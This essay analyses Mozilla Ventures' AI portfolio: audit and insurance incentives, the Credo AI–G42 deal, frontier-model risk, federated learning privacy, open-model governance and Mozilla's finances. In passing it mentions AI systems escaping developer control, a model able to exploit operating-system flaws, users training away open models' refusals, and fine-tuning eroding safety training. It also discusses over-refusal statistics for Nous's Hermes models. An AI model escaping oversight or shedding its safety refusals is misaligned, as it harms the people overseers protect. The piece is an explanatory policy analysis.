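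There is even less evidence on insurance. Leung and colleagues found no published claims data for any of the AI policies they studied. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. It recorded none from model drift, which seven products cover. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products cover it. Drift may be hard to see from outside, since a slowly worsening loan model is unlikely to make the news. Still, the mismatch gives little reason to think insurers have focused on the most common harms.

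A company that buys an audit usually picks the auditor, defines the task and can hire someone else the next year. An auditor who needs repeat business therefore has a reason to choose easy tests or soften the findings, even without intending to deceive anyone. Vendors of governance software have a milder version of this problem, because customers may leave if the software keeps blocking their projects.

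Defenders of paid audits can argue that professional rules and liability keep financial audits useful even though companies pay for them, but AI auditors have fewer settled standards to meet. Insurance gives them a better argument, because someone loses money if the assessment is wrong. Insurers bear most of that risk on Armilla's policies, although Armilla would struggle to keep their backing after heavy losses. Chaucer, which invested in Armilla's seed round, could lose money on both the policies and its shares. Still, insurers have a reason to worry only about harm that leads to a claim.

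Changing how auditors are chosen and paid may help more. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The method might not work as well for AI, because pollution is easier to remeasure than the fairness of a loan model. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence than anything the AI audit industry has produced about itself. None of the fund's companies sells audits arranged this way as its main business.

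### Credo AI's partnership with G42

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Credo AI announced a partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, to put AI governance into practice across the Middle East and the Global South. They also published a joint compendium on responsible AI. Mozilla Ventures' *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) presents the partnership as an example of trustworthy AI in practice and discusses no objections to it.

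G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian state. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the Emirati government used the messaging app ToTok to spy on its users. Later reports linked G42 to the app, whose makers denied the spying. Credo AI's software checks an AI system against the rules and policies that an organisation enters. If both local law and the customer's policy permit a form of surveillance, a system used for it could pass every check and still violate the privacy that the Mozilla Manifesto is meant to protect.

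The case for the partnership is that G42 will build and sell AI anyway. An inventory, named owners and documented tests could prevent ordinary failures in a hospital or a bank, and other organisations in the region might adopt the same practices. Refusing to work with G42 would probably not have stopped any surveillance. These are reasonable arguments for selling governance software to G42, but weaker ones for a joint publication on responsible AI, because it lends G42 some of Credo AI's reputation.

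The deal would be easier to defend if Credo AI could refuse to cover certain uses, or if outsiders could read the assessments. Mozilla Ventures mentions no such terms in its post. The fund could have said less about the partnership, though it could hardly have stopped it by voting, since a cheque of its average size would have bought about 0.3% of Credo AI.

### Frontier models and the demand for assurance

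These tools suit the common problems that a bank, a hospital or an employer can have with its own AI: biased decisions, wrong answers, broken rules and agents that do something they shouldn't. They do much less about risks from the most capable models themselves, such as help with building weapons, large-scale hacking, the theft of a model or a system that escapes its developer's control. Most customers rent these models from a developer and can't inspect how it trained them.

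ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* describes how Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model after finding that it could discover and exploit flaws in major operating systems and browsers. No regulation required this, and Anthropic made the decision before any ordinary customer had a system to register, monitor or insure.

Insurers also rely on most customers not having a loss at the same time, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model and suffer from the same fault. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this accumulated risk. A policy with a $25 million limit would also cover very little of the losses from a catastrophe. Governments could require developers to insure against catastrophic harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this as the largest possible shift from current practice,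 "for better or worse".

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This could create valuable contracts, but with only a handful of clients. An auditor would need staff who can judge dangerous capabilities and access to unreleased models. That work is different from documenting a loan model, and the fund's companies have no obvious head start in it.

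They stand to gain more from rules for ordinary businesses. The Next Web links demand for Galtea to the EU AI Act and its fines of up to €35 million, although that maximum applies only to banned practices and the limit is lower for most failures with high-risk systems. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies, which gives companies a reason to buy cover from Armilla.

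Demand that comes from rules can also disappear if the rules are withdrawn. In 2024 Credo AI said its revenue had tripled in a year, which Bloomberg linked partly to the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Demand also depends on enforcement, and Stan reported that the EU's unit for policing frontier models had only 36 people.

Other impact investors are entering the field. Omidyar Network's planned fund, code-named Project Alexandria, will invest in algorithm auditing and deepfake detection. On the investors' call that Mozilla Ventures reported, Chris Jurgens of Omidyar said investors should treat AI assurance as its own field of impact investing, like health or climate. Mike Kubzansky, Omidyar's outgoing head, is setting up an investor network alongside the fund. ImpactAlpha reports that the fund will also call for regulation.

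More money would help companies like Galtea, whose funding rounds are small. But an investor that owns audit companies profits when governments require audits, so it has a financial interest in the rules it recommends. Omidyar also has a stake in Anthropic, a developer that such companies might assess. Omidyar and two other foundations together invested $5 million in Anthropic, and ImpactAlpha reports that the holding has since grown about 30-fold.

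## Open-source AI companies and the fund's place in Mozilla's AI strategy

Mozilla wants the fund's open-source AI companies to help weaken a few large developers' hold on AI. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, Mozilla calls those developers "Big AI" and proposes an open-source alternative that matches their capabilities and is not controlled by any single company. Open-source AI is AI whose parts others may inspect, use and change. People disagree about whether releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) is enough to make it open source, or whether the developer must also release the code and training data.

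Mozilla's model for open-source AI is the early web, where open standards beat closed services such as AOL. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* argues that open-source AI could do the same, because small models now run well on hardware that organisations already own, and governments want more control over their suppliers. It also cites Pinterest, which attributed millions of dollars in savings to open-source AI.

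These are good reasons for customers to choose open models, but somebody still has to pay to train them. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. In its strategy, Mozilla lists the threat that large technology companies and China might stop releasing open models, which would leave its plan "obsolete / outflanked".

### What Mozilla wants from the fund

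In its strategy, Mozilla concedes that it is not yet a significant force in open-source AI. It counts the fund's holdings in more than ten companies, including Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, as one of its main assets in the field.

Mozilla also uses the fund as a "radar" for trends, talent and partners. Investors hear what founders are building before the products are public, and which ideas customers have rejected. Mozilla can learn from a startup even if it later fails, and may learn nearly as much from a small investment as from a large one. Gathering this information is therefore a more realistic goal for a $35 million fund than changing the industry, although its value is hard to measure.

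The fund was also a test of the double bottom line, which Mozilla now applies to its own organisations, where it has far more control than over a startup. Financial returns take longer to achieve than the fund's other aims.

Mozilla.ai, which is easily confused with the fund, builds software itself. One of its tools, any-llm, gives developers a single interface to models from different providers, so they can switch more easily. The Foundation put $30 million into Mozilla.ai, almost as much as Mozilla set aside for the fund. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Mozilla.ai planned to seek outside investors in early 2026.

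The Foundation also runs fellowships, an incubator and grant programmes, on which Mozilla says it has spent $125 million since 2020. Unlike the fund's investments, grants can support work that will never make a profit. Another new body, Mozilla Studio, also seems to belong to the Foundation, because Mozilla's jobs page listed a vacancy for the Studio's vice president under the Foundation in mid-2026. The Studio's exact purpose is unclear.

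Mozilla Data Collective is a platform where communities share language and cultural data on their own terms. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) incubated it and committed up to $10 million, of which it had paid $5 million by May. In September, Mozilla Data Collective (2026) announced that it had raised $5 million. It is unclear whether Mozilla Ventures took part, and some of the money may have come from the Foundation, which had the same amount left to pay. Amy Keating sits on the boards of both the fund and the Data Collective. If the fund did invest, Mozilla was backing its own subsidiary, which is weaker evidence of a company's promise than an investment from an outsider.

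### Flower and training without pooling data

Flower is the fund's clearest example of a startup becoming part of Mozilla's own plans. It makes software for federated learning, the method that Secure AI Labs used to keep patient records inside hospitals. In the standard version, federated averaging, several organisations train one model together in rounds. A server sends the same model to every participant, and each trains it on its own records and returns the changed weights. The server averages the weights, counting participants with more records more heavily, and sends out the result for the next round.

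Suppose two hospitals hold 100 and 300 records. After training, a particular weight is 0.2 at the first hospital and 0.6 at the second. The server calculates:

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) ÷ 400 = 0.5

A plain average would be 0.4, and would give each record at the small hospital three times as much influence as one at the large hospital. The weighted average gives every record equal influence, but if the small hospital's patients are unusual, the shared model may work poorly for them.

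The updates can reveal the records even though the records stay where they are. For example, a very simple model might predict a test result by multiplying a patient's age by one weight and adding a second weight. Suppose a hospital trains it on a single patient, aged 54, and the prediction is too high by 2. Standard training changes the first weight in proportion to the error times the age, 2 × 54 = 108, and the second in proportion to the error, 2. Anyone who sees both changes can find the patient's age by dividing the first change by the second.

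Training on many patients at once mixes their records, which makes this much harder, though not always impossible. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from shared updates. Participants can add random noise to their updates, but this makes the model less accurate. They can also encrypt the updates so that the server sees only the total, although two hospitals could still work out each other's updates, as in the secret-sharing example.

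Mozilla has two plans for Flower. One is a set of experiments in which independent developers could use data from people's various apps if those people consent. The other is to spread the work of training and running AI over many computers, so that developers depend less on huge data centres.

The second plan is much harder. Federated training divides the computing among participants without reducing the total, and it adds a lot of network traffic. A model with 8 billion weights is about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and in the basic method every participant downloads and uploads all of it in every round. Developers can compress the updates or train only part of the model, but the approach still looks better suited to training small models than to competing with the largest ones.

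### Earning money from open tools

Union.ai, Jozu and Oumi joined the portfolio in 2025. Union.ai bases its business on Flyte, an open-source tool that runs the steps of a data or AI job in the right order. Jozu packages a model with the code, data and settings it needs, so that a company can move and track them as one unit. Oumi helps organisations train their own open models, which Mozilla says takes "days, not months".

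A company that gives its software away has to charge for something else, usually for running it, supporting it or adding features that large customers need. Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment* mentions single sign-on, control over what each employee may do, and audit logs. A bank may refuse to use a tool without these features. Keeping them closed makes customers depend on the company again, but opening them lets a large cloud provider offer the same service and keep the revenue.

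Flyte is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, so Union.ai can't simply make it proprietary. That should reassure customers who worry about being locked in, and it makes outside programmers more willing to contribute, but it also helps Union.ai's competitors. The founders respond that a community is harder to copy than code. This is plausible for a widely used tool, but it doesn't help a startup that hasn't yet attracted a community.

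These views come from the fund's own report, which contains 16 essays, on its meeting of 50 founders from 30 companies at the 2025 Mozilla Festival. The founders were frank about some difficulties, such as the cost of training large models and customers choosing the biggest supplier because nobody gets fired for it. But about half of the portfolio companies did not attend, and founders have little reason to criticise an investor in its own publication. One of the report's lessons is that startups should choose "aligned investors", and Mozilla Ventures promotes itself to startups as one.

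### Lelapa AI and the ownership of language

Lelapa AI, a South African company, builds AI for African languages. Many AI systems were trained mostly on internet text, where these languages are scarce, and the resulting mistakes can be dangerous. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken, which a model might translate as her having "thrown away water".

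Lelapa AI treats language data as cultural property. Its licensing model, which draws on Māori ideas about data sovereignty, is meant to ensure that the communities share in the value. If the remedy were simply to collect more data and publish it for anyone to use, large developers would be best able to profit, and speakers might end up paying for products built from their own recordings.

This conflicts with the standard definition of open source, which doesn't allow a licence to discriminate between users or purposes. A licence that charged foreign companies more or barred some uses would not qualify. Lelapa AI gives up some openness to give the speakers more control. That seems fair when the alternative is to give the data to companies that need no subsidy, but it means "open source" doesn't accurately describe everything the fund supports in this area.

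Enforcement is another problem. Once a developer has copied a dataset, the community may never learn what the developer trained on it, and a small company would struggle to prove a breach in court. Somebody must also decide who may set terms for a language with millions of speakers.

Mozilla Data Collective offers a more practical form of control. People who upload data can require others to request access before downloading it, and in May the company said uploaders would soon be able to set a price. They would keep the whole fee, and the buyer would pay a further 5% to the platform. These controls still don't show what the buyer does with the data afterwards.

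Large developers are becoming more interested in such data. Pollard reports that Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation are among 60 partners in a Gates Foundation coalition to make AI work in underrepresented languages. These developers could become valuable customers for companies like Lelapa AI, or make such companies unnecessary by releasing good models of their own.

### Nous Research, Adaption and the meaning of "trustworthy"

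Mozilla's definition of trustworthy AI has two halves, people's agency and accountability. Nous Research, another portfolio company, fits the first better than the second. It releases open models that refuse requests less often than most. Its 2025 technical report on the Hermes 4 models presents this as a strength and measures it with a test of requests that other models often refuse. Hermes 4 scored about 57%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 17%.

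Nous has a reasonable case. Models often refuse harmless requests from novelists, doctors and security researchers, and a company's idea of what is acceptable may not be the user's. Nous's test also rewards refusal in three categories: harm to children, human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. But a high score alone can't show whether a model has stopped refusing harmless requests or started helping with dangerous ones. The developer also can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers. Calling such a model trustworthy makes sense if the main worry is a company controlling its users, but much less sense if it is what some users will do to other people.

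Mozilla Ventures describes its investment in Adaption as backing a "bet against brute-force AI", meaning that models should adapt to new situations instead of just growing larger. Adaption's AutoScientist automates fine-tuning, the further training that teaches an existing model a particular skill. Engineers normally choose examples and settings, train the model, test it and try again. Automating more of this work could let a hospital or a small company adapt a model without hiring specialists, which fits Mozilla's aim of spreading control over AI more widely.

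AutoScientist removes people from some of the decisions, though it is far from an AI system that designs its own successor. Software that optimises a model for one skill may damage other qualities it wasn't set to measure. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples were harmless. A customer would therefore need to test the finished model for more than the desired skill and keep a record of what the software changed. Whether AutoScientist can be called "trustworthy" depends more on these checks than on the automation.

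### Whether open AI is easier to govern

Mozilla Ventures argued for openness in general after the Delhi summit in February 2026. It said that investors funding only closed systems would lead to concentration and dependency, while open infrastructure gives people systems they can "actually inspect and govern".

The claim about inspection is mostly right. With the weights, an outside researcher can test a model without the developer's permission, study its internal workings and check that nobody has changed it. A hospital can run its own copy and keep patient data in the building. But the weights alone don't explain why a model behaves as it does, and without the training data a researcher may not be able to trace the source of a bias.

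Governing open models is more complicated. The hospital can decide exactly how to use its copy, but nobody can recall the others. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can correct it, ban an abusive customer or withdraw it. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it. They can also train away its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor what they do next. Anthropic could not have restricted access to Mythos if it had already released the model's weights.

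Supporters of openness reply that a new model should be judged by how much it adds to the tools wrongdoers already have. If a closed model, an older open one or a search engine would help them just as much, releasing the new model adds little risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and found that existing research was too limited to measure the added risk for most kinds of misuse. Openness also helps defenders, who can study and repair systems without waiting for a vendor. Closed models have dangers too, because thieves may steal the weights and, even without theft, a few companies would hold great power.

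These replies work well for models no more capable than those already available. They are weaker near the frontier, where a release may give people an ability they could not get elsewhere and where nobody can undo a mistake. A developer can reduce the risk by testing a model thoroughly and giving a small group access first, but this only helps if the developer is willing to cancel the release. According to Mozilla Ventures, governments treated open-source AI as a security risk at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and as central to AI's future in Delhi, but this change in political mood is weak evidence about the risk itself.

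The objection hardly applies to most of the open-source companies here. Flyte coordinates computing jobs, Flower connects participants in training, and Jozu packages files. A release by Nous deserves more caution, and would deserve much more if its models approached the frontier. The fund could support open tools for everyone and still ask a company to withhold the weights of an unusually dangerous model.

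### The $1.4 billion and the case for Firefox

On 27 January 2026, Surman told CNBC that Mozilla was assembling "a rebel alliance of sorts" against the AI giants, according to PYMNTS's *Mozilla Recruits Partners to Take on AI Goliaths*. Several outlets then reported that Mozilla would spend its $1.4 billion on the allies. For instance, eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* says Mozilla plans to use its reserves "to support mission-driven AI projects".

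The $1.4 billion is Mozilla's entire reserves, not a budget for AI. Mozilla's own wording invited the confusion, because *Investing in a rebel alliance* describes "focusing" the reserves, along with Mozilla's brand and people, on changing the balance of power in AI. Mozilla may not need to draw on the reserves much, since its planned spending for 2026 is about $650 million, close to the $658.5 million that Firefox brought in during 2024.

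About 80% of the planned spending, or $520 million, is for core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird. The remaining $130 million or so covers AI features, developer tools, grants and startups. Ten new investments at the fund's average of $275,000 would cost $2.75 million, or about 0.4% of the year's spending, before any follow-on investments. The full $35 million fund, which is spread over several years, equals about 5% of this year's planned spending.

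The gap with the "giants" is far larger. By January 2026, OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion, according to PitchBook figures in Storyboard18's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (2026). The next month, OpenAI announced a further $110 billion and Anthropic another $30 billion, bringing their combined total to at least $230 billion. The fund has about 15 cents for every $1,000 of that. Storyboard18 also reported that the fund was seeking more capital, but no plausible amount would close the gap. Mozilla's strategy can only work if open-source projects get most of their money and labour from elsewhere.

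Some Firefox users think Mozilla shouldn't pursue this AI strategy. They argue that many things are useful but aren't Mozilla's job, and that it should focus on the browser that funds everything else. Mozilla's own strategy gives their view some support. In it, Mozilla admits that Firefox and Thunderbird are widely seen as outdated, and describes its record of turning ideas into results as "mixed" and "slow".

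Mozilla's *What we're building* replies that Firefox "remains our biggest priority", and the budget supports this. Closing the fund would free very little money for the browser. The critics have a stronger argument about leaders' attention, since the same senior people oversee Firefox, an AI lab, a data platform and a venture fund, and each new project adds to their work.

Mozilla's best defence is that even an excellent browser might not protect its income, most of which comes from search. In its strategy, Mozilla expects search advertising to decline sharply as people turn to AI for answers. This is a good reason to find other sources of revenue, but the fund is unlikely to be a large one. It might receive about $14 million from a billion-dollar sale, which would equal about eight days of Firefox's income.
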